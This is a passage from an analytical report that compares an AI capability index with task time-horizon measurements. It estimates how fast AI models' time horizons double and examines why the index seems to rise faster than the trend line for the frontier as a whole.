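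| Period | ECI points gained | Doublings of the horizon | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to o1 | 16.5 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| o1 to o3 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| o3 to GPT-6 Astra | 18.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The index rises by an average of 4.2 points per doubling of the horizon. At 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every 100 days, and at 29 points a year, about every 53. If the index rose by 29 points a year and the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, each doubling would correspond to 8.7 points. Nguyen and Fithian showed that the relation between human time and difficulty for AI isn't uniform, and nobody knows its shape for tasks longer than 30 hours. But 8.7 is well outside the range in the table, so a change in this relation is unlikely to fully explain the index's faster rise.

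A simpler reason is that the two measures cover different models. METR's trend line follows the best models it has measured from any company, whereas the AECI result covers only Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones. If a company speeds up while catching up with its rivals, its own index rises faster than the overall frontier. METR's estimate of a 1.4-times speed-up across all developers would shorten a 100-day doubling time to about 72 days, or 2.4 months, which is within Kinniment and colleagues' interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months.

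A line fitted over several years also responds slowly to a recent change. If the horizon's growth rate doubled in October 2025, the slope fitted to evenly spaced models from March 2024 to September 2026 would rise by only about 30%. The fitted doubling time would fall from 100 days to 77, which is again inside the November interval.

Comparing individual models avoids this averaging and gives a result closer to steady growth. From Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, the horizon doubled about every 98 days, compared with every 100 days from Claude 3 Opus to Opus 4.5. If it had doubled every 50 days instead, GPT-6 Astra's horizon would have been around 300 hours, longer than any task METR has. Even if its true horizon were 80 hours, the doubling time would still be 74 days. METR has published no time horizons for Anthropic's unreleased models, whose scores are the main evidence of a speed-up.
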